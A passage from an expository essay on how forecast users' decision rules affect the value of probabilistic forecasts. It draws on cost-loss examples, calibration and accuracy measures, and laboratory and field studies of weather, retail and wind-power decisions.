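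Whether a user could end up worse off than with no forecast depends on whether their trigger is too high or too low. On the icy road, where the best fixed action is to protect, a user whose trigger is too low leaves the road unprotected only when this is right, so their average expense never exceeds 15. A user whose trigger is too high can pay more than 15, as the user of B does. When the event's frequency is below the user's ratio, the best fixed action is not to protect, and it is a trigger that is too low that can leave the user worse off than with no forecast.

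Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, describes a similar asymmetry for people who misjudge evidence. Someone who moves too little from their initial belief can never do worse than with no information, a result Whitmeyer credits to Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023). But a person who moves too far can lose heavily, because they abandon the action that was best without information when they should have kept it. Whitmeyer also notes that some information is always at least as good as none when judged by the beliefs on which the person acts, so a user who loses money with a forecast may see nothing wrong with it.

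### Miscalibrated forecasts taken at face value

A user may instead have the right trigger and a misleading forecast. Let π(*q*) be the frequency of the event on days with forecast *q*. The user protects if *q* exceeds θ but should protect if π(*q*) exceeds θ, so the action is wrong only when θ lies between the two:

extra expense = *L* × E[ |π(*q*) − θ| × 1(θ lies between *q* and π(*q*)) ].

In the earlier example, the forecast is 0.10 on days when the event occurs 30% of the time. A user with a ratio of 0.15 overpays by 15 per day on those days. The error doesn't harm a user with a ratio of 0.05, who would have protected anyway, or one with a ratio of 0.40, who is right to do nothing. Whether the user's ratio lies between the forecast probability and the observed frequency therefore matters more than the size of the calibration error.

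Ensemble forecasts can mislead in this way when they have few members. *Bayesian approach to decision making using ensemble weather forecasts* (Katz and Ehrendorfer, 2004) points out that studies of value usually treat the share of members with the event as its probability, which ignores the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of runs. If none of ten members shows a storm, the face-value probability is zero. A simple Bayesian estimate that starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely gives 1/12, or about 0.08, which is high enough for a user with a ratio of 0.05 to protect. Rodwell and colleagues describe storms that no member captured as a major issue for the ECMWF ensemble's forecasts of strong winds.

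A user who takes miscalibrated forecasts at face value may do worse than with no forecast. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) considers users who respond optimally to the stated probabilities and measures how far their payoffs fall short of those from the best fixed action. It takes the largest shortfall over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. If this is small, no such user would have done much better by ignoring the forecast.

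That guarantee doesn't extend to users with the wrong trigger, because the forecaster's error and the user's error can cancel. Suppose a forecaster doubles every probability and a user with a ratio of 0.15 acts when the forecast reaches 0.30. This user protects the road exactly when the true probability is at least 0.15, which is optimal. If the forecaster stopped exaggerating and the user kept the same trigger, the better forecast would leave the user worse off, because they would no longer protect the road at true probabilities between 0.15 and 0.30.

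The face-value formula needs π(*q*), which is hard to estimate if the forecaster uses many different probabilities. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the user's loss is the squared difference between a chosen number and the outcome. Practically every forecast value occurs only once, so someone who matched each value to its single outcome would conclude that the user should have chosen 0 or 1 every time. The apparent loss from trusting the forecast is therefore at least 1/9, however long the record, although the true loss is zero.

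Bairaktari and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the user's rule so that the user rounds the forecast and then acts as if the rounded probability were true. Each rounded value occurs often enough to give a meaningful estimate of how frequently the event follows it. With simple rounding, the number of levels should grow roughly as the cube root of the number of forecasts, which suggests about ten levels for a record of 1,000 days. They also propose a smoother measure that needs fewer data. Rounding loses a little precision, but it makes it possible to check whether the user should take the forecast at face value.

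### Why more skill can raise the expense

Let *g*(*p*) be the user's expected loss on a day with a calibrated forecast of *p*. A refinement replaces some forecast *p* with several others that average to *p*, such as 0.3 and 0.7 in place of 0.5. This changes the expected loss on those days from *g*(*p*) to the average of *g* over the new forecasts. If *g* is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph, then by Jensen's inequality every refinement lowers the expected loss or leaves it unchanged. If *g* is not concave, some refinement raises it.

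For the optimal user of the icy road, *g*(*p*) is the smaller of 100*p* and 15. It is concave because it rises in a straight line up to *p* = 0.15 and then stays flat. With a trigger of 0.5, *g* keeps rising to almost 50 and then drops to 15. On days when A forecasts 0.5, the user with this trigger pays 15. B splits these days into forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7, which cost 30 and 15, an average of 22.50. B also splits A's forecasts of 0.1 into 0 and 0.2, which leaves the average cost at 10. All of the extra cost under B therefore comes from days when A's forecast was just high enough to trigger action.

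*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) recounts how Morris DeGroot defined the information in an experiment in 1962 as the average reduction in uncertainty and noted that the measure of uncertainty must be concave to ensure that this average is never negative. For a user, *g* takes the place of the measure of uncertainty.

A trigger that differs from the ratio always produces a jump in *g*, upwards if the trigger is too low and downwards if it is too high, but a concave function can jump only at the ends of its range. Whitmeyer uses the same observation to prove a much broader result about people who may systematically distort the correct probability and then choose the best action for the distorted one. More information is certain never to harm such a person in any decision problem, and always to help in at least one, only if the person does not distort the probability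 at all.

Even a cautious distortion fails this test. In Whitmeyer's example, an option pays 20 if an event occurs and loses 30 if it does not, so it is worth taking when the event's probability is above 0.6. The user starts from 0.5 and moves only halfway towards the correct probability, so takes the option only when the correct probability is above 0.7. One forecast gives 0 on a third of occasions and 0.75 on the rest. The user takes the option at 0.75 and earns 5 on average over all occasions. A refined forecast splits the 0.75 into 0.625 and 0.875, equally often. The user now declines at 0.625, where the option is still worth taking, and the average falls to about 4.58. An optimal user would earn 5 with either forecast.

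When there are only two possible outcomes, there is one exception to this sort of harm. Refining the forecast never harms someone who treats every probability below some floor as the floor and every probability above some ceiling as the ceiling. They act optimally if their threshold for acting is between the floor and the ceiling, and otherwise take the same action every day.

*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) proves that, in general, no ranking of forecasts by their value to users with a given bias reproduces the order of informativeness unless those users revise their beliefs in an essentially Bayesian way.

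Concavity is a weaker condition than properness. If the induced score is proper, *g* is the lowest of several straight lines, one for each action in use, and so it is concave. The converse fails for a user who protects at random, with a probability equal to the forecast. This user's expected expense, *pC* + (1 − *p*)*pL*, is concave. With calibrated forecasts, the average expense is that of perfect foresight plus *L* times the Brier score, or 4.50 + 17 = 21.50 for A and 4.50 + 14.50 = 19 for B. Every improvement in the Brier score of a calibrated forecast helps this user, but protecting every day would cost less than using either forecast this way, at 15.

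The score this user induces is improper, because a forecaster could reduce the expense by announcing 1 whenever the true probability exceeds 0.15 and 0 otherwise. Brehmer and Gneiting discuss a closely related penalty, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. It is also improper, although under honest forecasting its expected value equals that of the Brier score up to a constant factor.

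### Partial compliance and random error

Few people follow a forecast every time. Suppose a user has the right trigger of 0.15 but acts on only half of the warnings, chosen at random, and otherwise leaves the road unprotected. Below the trigger, *g*(*p*) is 100*p*, and above it, *g*(*p*) is half of 15 plus half of 100*p*. The function is continuous at 0.15 and less steep above it, so *g* is concave. The expense falls from 21.25 with A to about 20.63 with B, which is half the saving of a user who always complies. The induced score is also proper, because this user can only choose between never protecting the road and protecting it half the time, and the second is better whenever the probability exceeds 0.15.

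The result changes if compliance depends on the forecaster's record. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, let compliance fall as the share of false warnings rises. In the icy road example, at the correct threshold of 0.15, half of the warnings from A are false. B also leads to warnings on the days with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.3, and 60% of its warnings are false. If the share of warnings that users follow equals the share that are correct, compliance is 50% with A and 40% with B. The average expense rises from 21.25 with A to 22.50 with B, although B is the better forecast and the warning threshold matches the users' costs.

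No function *g* of a single day's forecast can describe such users, because their response to today's warning depends on how the forecaster performs on other days. Compliance must therefore be recalculated for each forecasting system before averaging. In Roulston and Smith's simplest case, forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, compliance equals the warning threshold and protection costs almost nothing. Warning at every small risk would be pointless because nobody would respond, and expense is lowest at a threshold of about 0.58. They note that this is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. However, they assumed the form of the compliance function, and they describe the true relationship as poorly understood.

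Other studies account for how experience changes people's use of forecasts. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models users who learn by reinforcement whether to rely on a forecast. Forecasts have a lower relative value for these users than the standard calculation predicts, and the gap is widest at intermediate cost-loss ratios and intermediate skill. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a penalty for the loss of trust after repeated false alarms.

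People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with trust. In the logit choice model, the user protects with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*pL* − *C*)/*s*)),

where *s* sets the size of the random errors. The user tosses a fair coin when the two actions are equally good, and rarely errs when one is better by several times *s*. Economists call this behaviour quantal response. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022), which studies what information to give such a user, cites work by Matějka and McKay that derives the model from limited attention.

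The expected loss under logit choice is smooth, but it is concave only where the difference between *pL* and *C* is less than about 2.4 times *s*, and slightly convex elsewhere. If *s* is 5, the user pays 13.19 on average with A and 11.94 with B. But splitting only the 0.5 in A, into 0.3 and 0.7, would raise this user's average expense from 13.19 to 13.35. The logit user hardly ever fails to protect at 0.5, but does so about 5% of the time at 0.3, where the advantage of protecting is smaller. The split would not affect an optimal user, who protects on all these days anyway.

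Random errors never make the logit user pay more than about 0.28 × *s* above the optimal expense on any day, so no refinement can raise the expense by more than that. The loss from a wrong trigger has no such limit, because the user makes the same error every time the forecast falls in the wrong range.

The average daily expenses of the different users are as follows.

| User | 0.3 every day (skill 0) | A (skill 0.19) | B (skill 0.31) | Perfect (skill 1) |
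|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 15 | 12.50 | 11.25 | 4.50 |
| Trigger of 0.5 | 30 | 12.50 | 16.25 | 4.50 |
| Complies half the time | 22.50 | 21.25 | 20.63 | 17.25 |
| Complies less after false alarms | 25.50 | 21.25 | 22.50 | 4.50 |
| Logit choice, *s* = 5 | 15.71 | 13.19 | 11.94 | 5.00 |
| Protects with probability *p* | 25.50 | 21.50 | 19 | 4.50 |

### Accuracy measures and the users they assume

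So far the decision rule has determined the score. One can also start from a familiar measure of accuracy and work out whose losses it describes. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) does this for classifiers, programs that assign cases to one of two classes, often using an estimated probability. It defines a threshold-choice method as a rule for setting the trigger, which may or may not take the user's costs into account. It then calculates the average loss over users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

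In the cost-loss problem, the excess expenses θ and 1 − θ both average one half over the evenly spread users. If everyone uses the same fixed trigger, each wrong decision therefore costs one half on average, and twice the average loss is the error rate. If each user draws a trigger at random between 0 and 1, they protect with probability *q*, and twice the average loss is the absolute difference between *q* and the outcome. If each user sets the trigger equal to their own ratio, twice the average loss is the Brier score, as before.

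The difference between the mean absolute error and the Brier score therefore measures how much these users gain by adjusting the trigger to their costs. For a calibrated forecast, the mean absolute error is twice the Brier score, so choosing triggers at random doubles the average loss.

Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it. It depends only on the order of the forecasts. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that it measures the losses of users who act on a set share of cases, as in some medical screening, rather than at a set probability. If a user with ratio θ protects in the 1 − θ of cases with the highest forecasts, twice the average loss is

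*o*(1 − *o*)(1 − 2 AUC) + 1/3,

where *o* is the frequency of the event. Even a perfect ranking, with an AUC of 1, leaves a loss of at least 1/12, because the share of cases that a user treats does not depend on how many events there are.

How users choose their triggers can reverse the ranking of two models. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared a naive Bayes classifier with a decision tree on the same test data.

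| How users set the trigger | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the user's own ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To reach a share of cases set by the ratio | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranked the cases better than the other model, with an AUC of 0.791 against 0.671, but its probabilities were poor. It was the better choice for users who relied only on the ranking, but the worse one for users who took the probabilities at face value. Users who relied on the ranking also had a lower loss when they acted on a share of cases than when they set the probability threshold to match their costs, because that method is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated.

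The same measure can describe different users. The error rate at a trigger of 0.5 is the loss of optimal users for whom protection costs exactly half the potential loss, and also the average loss across users with every possible cost-loss ratio who all act at 0.5. On the icy road, this error rate falls from 0.30 with A to 0.20 with B, so users with that trigger gain from B on average. An individual user gains only if protection costs more than 30. For anyone who pays less, A is the better forecast because B's warnings come too rarely.

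## Finding out how people use forecasts

To work out what a forecast is worth to a user, an analyst needs to know the user's decision rule. The analyst can infer it from records of past actions, ask the user, or run an experiment with known payoffs. With any of these methods, the analyst can confuse a user who makes mistakes with one who has unusual costs, and this can change which of two forecasts appears better.

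### Operating records

A road authority that keeps its forecasts and a log of its gritting runs can estimate its own trigger. It groups the days by forecast probability and calculates how often it gritted in each group. A jump from never gritting to always gritting suggests a fixed trigger. A gradual rise suggests random errors, as in the logit model, or the use of information besides the forecast. In that case, a logistic regression can estimate the forecast probability at which the authority grits half the time.

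We can't tell from the record how the authority would respond to probabilities that weren't in its forecasts. Suppose it received forecast B for 1,000 days and protected the icy road only when the forecast was 0.7. Its trigger could be anywhere above 0.3 and up to 0.7. Now suppose a third forecaster replaces B's 0.7 with 0.5 on half of those days and 0.9 on the other half. With a trigger of 0.4, the authority would protect the road on all of those days and pay 15 a day. With a trigger of 0.6, it would leave the road unprotected when the forecast was 0.5, and its average expense across all of those days would be 32.50. Averaged over the whole year, the two triggers differ by about 4.40 a day, although both fit the old record equally well.

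Records also tend to omit what else the user knew. A manager who did nothing when the forecast probability was 0.7 may have had a reassuring reading from a roadside sensor, but an analyst who looks only at the forecast would count the inaction as an error. Outsiders may not get the records at all. Rodwell and colleagues mention that commercial users can be reluctant to reveal how they would act in a given scenario.

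### Asking people for their trigger

*Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, by Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, describes the event where visitors gave the answers used to set the weights for the User Brier Score. The 74 participants had two decisions to make. One was whether to plan a trip to the beach in five days' time, given the probability of a dry day above 20°C. The other was whether to leave a campsite because of potentially dangerous winds the next day. The organisers encouraged participants to imagine who would be with them and how far from home they would be.

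Most participants would go to the beach if the probability of good weather exceeded about 0.7. They generally left the campsite at lower probabilities, and Rodwell and colleagues concluded that a forecast presenter should certainly raise the alarm at 0.3. Informal interviews with the public produced similar distributions.

A stated trigger implies something about a person's feelings. Let *G* be the benefit of acting if the event occurs, and *K* the harm from acting if it does not, both compared with not acting. Acting is worthwhile when *pG* exceeds (1 − *p*)*K*, so the best trigger is

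*K* / (*K* + *G*).

On the icy road, *K* is 15 and *G* is 85, which gives a trigger of 0.15. For someone with a beach trigger of 0.7, a wet day at the beach must be about 2.3 times as bad as a fine day there is good. For a camper with a trigger of 0.3, avoiding the storm must matter about 2.3 times as much as cutting the holiday short unnecessarily.

Participants' explanations fitted this kind of balancing. One hated sitting on a wet beach and added that "with three kids it's quite an expedition". Rodwell and colleagues concluded that people were trying to take the optimal action. However, the participants who stated the triggers also supplied the evidence about their feelings. Without a separate measure of *K* and *G*, we can't tell a participant who chose badly from one with unusual preferences. One participant with a campsite trigger of 0.7 didn't really go camping and thought the family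 could make an adventure of holding down the tent. Rodwell and colleagues attributed such answers partly to a lack of experience with dangerous weather.

In a follow-up at an online workshop in 2020, 27 participants each chose their own decision about strong winds. The organisers lowered the probability from 1 towards 0, and participants raised a hand when they would change their decision. The most common trigger was 0.3. One participant would secure a sun canopy for a wedding at 0.1, while another would protect a working windmill only at 0.5, because the alternative was electric milling. In the discussion, participants noted that the probabilities offered might influence the answers, and that people are more likely to go ahead despite bad weather if the occasion is rare. Even an honestly stated trigger may therefore not apply on another occasion.

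### A benchmark for experiments

An experimenter can remove much of the doubt about costs by setting the payoffs. But the raw results can still be misleading if the forecast made little difference to what participants could earn. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing participants with an imaginary rational agent who faces the same task. The agent's expected payoff without the forecast is the baseline, and its expected payoff with the forecast is the benchmark. The difference is the forecast's value to a user who acts optimally.

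In their worked example, someone must decide whether to salt a parking lot. The penalty for salting is 10 points if the temperature stays above freezing and zero if it doesn't. The penalty for not salting is 100 points if it freezes. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, with equal probability. A larger standard deviation means a higher chance of freezing.

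| Standard deviation | Probability of freezing | Expected payoff without salt | Expected payoff with salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62% | −0.62 | −9.94 |
| 3 | 4.78% | −4.78 | −9.52 |
| 4 | 10.56% | −10.56 | −8.94 |
| 5 | 15.87% | −15.87 | −8.41 |

The trigger formula gives 10/110, or about 0.091 (given as 0.1 in the paper). An agent who knows only the average probability of 7.96% never salts and earns an average of −7.96, which is the baseline. An agent who is given the standard deviation salts in the last two cases and earns an average of −5.69, so the forecast value is 2.27 points.

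A display that shows only the expected temperature is worthless here, because it always shows 5°C. Wu and colleagues also consider paying participants $1 per decision plus one cent per point. Someone who ignored the forecast could expect 92.0 cents per decision, and someone who used it perfectly could expect 94.3 cents. With a difference of only 2.3 cents, poor results might only show that participants didn't bother to look at the forecast.

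Once participants have made their decisions, the benchmark can help to explain a shortfall. Wu and colleagues take each action a participant chose, look up how often the event occurred when the participant chose it, and replace it with the best action for that frequency. They call the resulting payoff the calibrated behavioural score. They then express three losses as shares of the forecast value:

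- Information loss is the best benchmark across all displays minus the benchmark for the display that the participant saw.
- Belief loss is the benchmark for that display minus the calibrated score. It measures how far the participant failed to tell different cases apart.
- Optimisation loss is the calibrated score minus the actual payoff. It measures how far the participant failed to turn the information into good actions.

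Someone who always does the opposite of the rational agent, salting only when the standard deviation is 2 or 3, averages a score of −11.48. Their actions still separate the safe days from the risky ones perfectly, so their calibrated score equals the benchmark of −5.69 and the whole shortfall is optimisation loss.

Someone who reads every probability correctly but salts only above 0.12 will salt only when the standard deviation is 5. This person averages −6.09, a shortfall of 18% of the forecast value. Salting and not salting are each still the best response to the average frequency of freezing on the days the person chose them, so the optimisation loss is zero. The method counts the loss from a wrong trigger as belief loss, as though the person had misread the display.

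Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the breakdown has limited use when people choose between only two actions, because people with different beliefs can take the same action. They suggest giving people more options or asking them directly what they believe. An experimenter who suspects a wrong trigger therefore needs to record both the probability participants perceive and the action they choose.

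### Catching the bus

Wu and colleagues applied the benchmark to an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2018), in which participants chose when to arrive at a bus stop. They had to wait if they arrived early and take the next bus if they arrived late. Each participant made 40 decisions under one of three payoff schemes and saw one of several displays of the bus's predicted arrival time. Fernandes and colleagues reported that with one display, a chart of 50 dots, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the optimal payoff.

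This was less impressive than it sounded, because a rational agent who never looked at the display and always arrived at the best fixed time would have earned 92.1%, 90.1% and 96.4% of the optimum under the three schemes. Under the first scheme, that agent would have earned 1,078.7 coins and the optimum was 1,171.8, so the forecast could add only 93.1 coins.

Participants chose their arrival times to the minute, which is precise enough for the breakdown of losses to be informative. Information loss was greatest, at about 7%, for a text message based on a 99% probability. Participants' choices reflected most of the available information, at least 80% under the first scheme. Optimisation loss was a large part of the shortfall and was greatest for people who saw an interval. These participants had noticed that buses differed but hadn't adjusted their arrival times correctly.

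Wu and colleagues also ranked the displays differently from the original paper, with short text messages doing best. That ranking is less reliable because they could reproduce the original payoffs only to within 100 coins, which is more than the entire forecast value under any of the schemes.

Their other reanalysis shows why analysts should be careful with stated beliefs. In an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2021), participants decided whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports game and estimated the chance that the team would score higher with the player than without. They earned close to the benchmark, and more than they would have earned by acting optimally on their own stated probabilities. An analyst who relied on those probabilities would have underestimated how well the participants used the displays.

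*Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (Nanayakkara, Kim and colleagues, 2024) extended the benchmark to a decision about how much information to acquire. Analysts explored a confidential database that added noise to every answer, and they could use a limited budget to make some answers more precise. Their allocation of the budget achieved over half of the utility available from that choice. They lost more utility by failing to extract and report the information in the answers than by allocating the budget badly.

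### Probabilities in the laboratory

The experiment most like the icy road decision is a cost-loss game in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), which 240 students played for 100 rounds each. In each round, they could pay to avoid the risk of losing 100 tokens. Paying cost 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the rest. Everyone knew that the probability of a loss would average 50%. Some students also saw the probability for the round, some saw a recommendation to pay or take the risk, and some saw both. The table shows how often they chose the action with the higher expected payoff.

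| Cost and best action | No forecast | Probability | Recommendation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, pay | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| 25, take the risk | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| 75, take the risk | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| 75, pay | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |

Without a forecast, it was best to pay every time when the cost was 25 and never when it was 75. Probabilities were much better than recommendations at getting students to depart from these defaults, but worse at keeping students to them.

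False alarms explain part of the difference. Bolton and Katok counted a forecast as a false alarm whenever the action it implied turned out to be wrong. Students who had seen more false alarms were less likely to depart from the default when they should have. The effect was stronger for students who saw recommendations without probabilities. In a second study, with 118 students, explaining how the recommendation followed from the probability was not an adequate substitute for showing the probability.

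The students who saw only probabilities mostly erred by taking the risk when they should have paid at a cost of 25, and by paying when they should have taken the risk at a cost of 75. Both errors are consistent with triggers between the correct value and one half. Risk aversion would explain why they paid too often at 75, but not why they paid too rarely at 25.

The incentives were small, however. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a rational agent would gain about 3 tokens a round from the forecast, or 31 cents over the whole session, whereas students earned $17 on average. Some of the errors may reflect a reasonable decision not to concentrate very hard.

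Other laboratory work also found that probabilities help but that people don't use them fully. Bolton and Katok cite a 2006 experiment by Roulston and colleagues in which decisions fell short of the greatest possible benefit. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked participants to decide when to salt roads. Those who received information about the uncertainty of the temperature forecast made better decisions and showed greater trust.

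### Orders pulled towards the mean

The newsvendor problem replaces the choice between two actions with a choice of quantity. A shop orders stock before it knows demand, and unsold stock is worthless. If each item costs *c* and sells for *s*, the most profitable order is the quantile of demand at probability (*s* − *c*)/*s*. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) gave people such a task with a known distribution of demand. People ordered too little when the profit margin was high and too much when it was low. In both cases, their orders lay between the optimum and mean demand. Later experiments have repeatedly found the same bias toward mean demand.

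The pull towards mean demand reduces profit by a larger percentage when the margin is small. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and items sell for 12. If each item costs 3, the best order is 75 and the expected profit is 337.50. If each costs 9, the best order is 25 and the expected profit is 37.50. Someone who goes halfway from the best order to the mean of 50 orders 62.5 in the first case and 37.5 in the second. Either error reduces the expected profit by about 9.40, which is 3% of the profit in the first case and 25% in the second.

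The link between skill and value also depends on which mean users adjust their orders toward. Suppose a better forecast shows that demand for the cheap item will be between 80 and 100, so the best order is 95. A user who goes halfway to the forecast's own mean of 90 orders 92.5 and loses less than 2 compared with the optimum, and this loss shrinks as the forecast becomes more precise. A user who goes halfway to the long-run mean of 50 orders 72.5, which is below the lowest possible demand, and loses 135. An experimenter would have to vary the forecast to distinguish these two users, because the two means are the same when demand has the same distribution in every round.

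### Wind-power traders

*How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* (Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people who work with such forecasts played a game about an offshore wind farm that may shut down in very high winds. They chose whether to sell all of the expected output in advance or only half. Selling everything earned 5,000 if the farm kept running and lost 5,000 if it shut down. Selling half earned 2,500 if the farm kept running and nothing if it shut down. Selling half earns more on average when the probability of a shutdown exceeds one third.

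Participants faced 12 real forecast situations. In each, they made a decision using single-number forecasts, then saw a probabilistic forecast giving a range of possible wind speeds and power output, and could change their decision. *Decision-making in energy markets under uncertainty* (Bessa, 2022) reports 105 participants, all from the energy industry, although Möhrlen and colleagues report 120. Income was slightly higher with the probabilistic forecasts. More than 10% of participants changed their decision in nine of the situations, and 48% did in one of them. Afterwards, 93% preferred some type of probabilistic forecast.

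The improvement varied between situations. In one, the forecast range looked narrow, and participants wrongly took the risk of selling everything.

The order of the forecasts weakens the comparison. *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa, 2021) points out that participants were deciding whether to abandon a choice they had already made, and that people often revise their beliefs too little. The small gain in income therefore doesn't show how they would have done with the probabilistic forecast alone. The second experiment separates the two forecast types into blocks of 20 cases in random order. Participants also report how confident they are in each decision and which cues they used.

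Another difficulty is that participants had to judge whether a shutdown would happen in any hour of the period, but the charts showed a separate range for each hour. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 10% in each of six hours. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one shutdown is 47%, and selling half is better. If a shutdown would affect either all six hours or none, the chance is only 10%, and selling everything is better. The hourly ranges are the same in both cases, so a participant who chose badly may have had a good trigger but lacked the information to apply it.

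### Learning whether to trust a forecast

A user's rule may also change with experience. In *What is the true value of forecasts?*, Millner models users who learn by reinforcement, repeating choices that have worked well, rather than assuming that they know how good a forecast is. The model multiplies the usual relative value by an adjustment factor that depends on the user's cost-loss ratio and the forecast's skill.

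A simplified model shows why the shortfall can be largest when a forecast has intermediate skill. Let *V* be the relative value of a forecast to someone who always uses it optimally, and suppose that a learner uses it on a share *λ* of occasions and otherwise takes the best fixed action. The learner's relative value is *λV*, so the shortfall is (1 − *λ*)*V*. If the forecast has little skill, *V* is small, and so is the shortfall. If it has great skill, the learner soon comes to rely on it, so *λ* is close to 1 and the shortfall is again small. A forecast of intermediate skill is worth using but fails often enough to discourage people from using it. For example, if *λ* equalled *V*, the shortfall would be *V*(1 − *V*), which is largest when *V* is one half.

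The cost-loss ratio matters for a similar reason. A user whose protection is extremely cheap or extremely expensive relative to the loss it prevents will do nearly the same thing every day, so the forecast adds little value that sub-optimal use could reduce. At intermediate ratios, the user's action depends on the forecast more often.

In Bolton and Katok's game, students took the best action more often in later rounds, when the analysis controlled for the number of false alarms they had seen. False alarms reduced this improvement. A trigger estimated from a user's first season may therefore not hold in the fifth, or after a change of forecaster.

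### Mistakes or missing costs

Someone who appears to use a forecast badly may be responding correctly to costs that the analyst left out. The neighbour on the icy road protects only when the probability is 0.4 or above. This trigger is too high if protection costs 15. But if every gritting run also disrupts traffic, at an unrecorded cost of 25, protection actually costs 40 and 0.4 is the right trigger.

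The two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about which forecast is better for the neighbour. If the true cost is 15, the neighbour is worse off with B, even though B is more skilful. If the true cost is 40, the same actions cost 25 a day with A and 22.50 with B, so the neighbour is better off with B. An analyst who has the forecasts, the actions and the weather, but not the full costs, can't tell which explanation is true.

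The missing item may be something other than money. A manager may care about blame, or mind one terrible winter more than several mediocre ones. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers users with the second concern, which an analysis of average expense ignores. In the laboratory, the missing item may be the effort of thinking about a decision worth a fraction of a cent.

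Yet some hidden cost or benefit will justify almost any single trigger, so the objection is hard to test until the known costs change. If the price of gritting doubled from 15 to 30, a neighbour with a hidden cost of 25 should raise the trigger from 0.4 to 0.55, while one who acts at 0.4 out of habit would not change it.

The experiments with both high and low costs are a version of this test. A hidden cost of paying could explain why Bolton and Katok's students paid too rarely when the cost was 25. But it would also make them pay too rarely when the cost was 75, and they paid too often. Risk aversion could explain why newsvendors order too little of a profitable item, but not why they order too much of an unprofitable one. In both cases, a pull towards the middle fits the errors better than any single missing cost.

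## Choosing between a single number, a quantile, a density and trajectories

A user with a sound decision rule can still choose badly if the forecast lacks information that the rule needs. The wind traders in the shutdown game had to judge a risk over several hours, but their charts showed only a separate range for each hour. For other decisions a single number is enough, and producing more detail takes effort without improving the choice.

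*Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets* (Beykirch, Janke and Steinke, 2022) identifies the simplest forecast that allows the best possible result in each of ten common electricity market decisions. Its reasoning also applies outside energy.

### A test for the form a decision needs

Take the expected utility of each action, drop every term that is the same for all actions, and see which features of the forecast distribution remain. The user needs only those features. Suppose the utility has the form

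*u*(*a*, *y*) = *h*(*y*) + *c*₁(*a*)*m*₁(*y*) + … + *c*ₖ(*a*)*m*ₖ(*y*).

The term *h*(*y*) doesn't depend on the action, so the user needs only the expected values of *m*₁(*Y*) to *m*ₖ(*Y*). The icy road example has one such function, which is 1 if ice forms and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is the probability of ice, so a yes-or-no decision of this kind needs only an event probability.

A form of forecast is not enough for a decision if two distributions can be identical in that form but call for different actions. A shop that buys an item for 3 and sells it for 12 should order 50 if demand is certain to be 50. If demand is equally likely to be 0 or 100, the shop should order 100, which earns 300 on average, compared with 150 for an order of 50. Mean demand is 50 in both cases, so the mean doesn't determine the best order.

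The test assumes that the user acts optimally. A shop that always orders the mean ignores everything else in the forecast, so a richer forecast has no value to it until the shop changes how it orders.

### When the mean is enough

The mean is enough when each action's payoff is linear in the uncertain quantity. Suppose a battery operator must decide today whether to buy a megawatt-hour at 3 a.m. tomorrow and sell it at 8 p.m. The expected profit is the difference between the two expected prices, however uncertain or correlated the prices are. Beykirch and colleagues show that expected prices are enough for any schedule fixed in advance, if only prices are uncertain. This holds even with start-up costs and other operating constraints, because the uncertain prices affect profit only by multiplying the volumes traded.

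The type of forecast needed changes if the seller can attach a minimum price to an offer. Without a price forecast, the operator of a power plant with a fuel cost of 40 per MWh and no start-up cost can offer its output at 40 and run it whenever the market price is higher. But if starting the plant is expensive, the best minimum price depends on whether the plant is likely to run in the next hour as well, so the operator needs the joint distribution of prices in neighbouring hours.

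Forecasters usually score a forecast of the mean by its squared error, but this score matches few users' losses. If a user acts on a forecast of *x* and the outcome is *y*, the loss compared with perfect foresight is

*u*(*a*\*(*y*), *y*) − *u*(*a*\*(*x*), *y*),

where *a*\*(*x*) is the best action for someone who is certain of *x*. For this to be proportional to (*x* − *y*)², errors in both directions must cost the same, and an error twice as large must cost four times as much. An error of a given size must also cost the same whether the outcome is high or low.

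Squared error can misstate the cost of small errors because, although any smooth loss is roughly quadratic when errors are small (a common defence of squared error), the size of the quadratic term can vary with the outcome. Suppose a shop that spends *a* on staff makes a profit of *y* ln *a* − *a* when *y* customers come. The best amount to spend equals the expected number of customers, so the shop needs only the mean. Yet expecting one customer too many costs the shop 0.047 when 10 customers come and only 0.005 when 100 come. Squared error penalises both errors equally, so it could rank a forecaster who does well on busy days above one who does well on quiet days, even though accuracy on quiet days is worth more to this shop.

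### The best wind-power offer is a quantile

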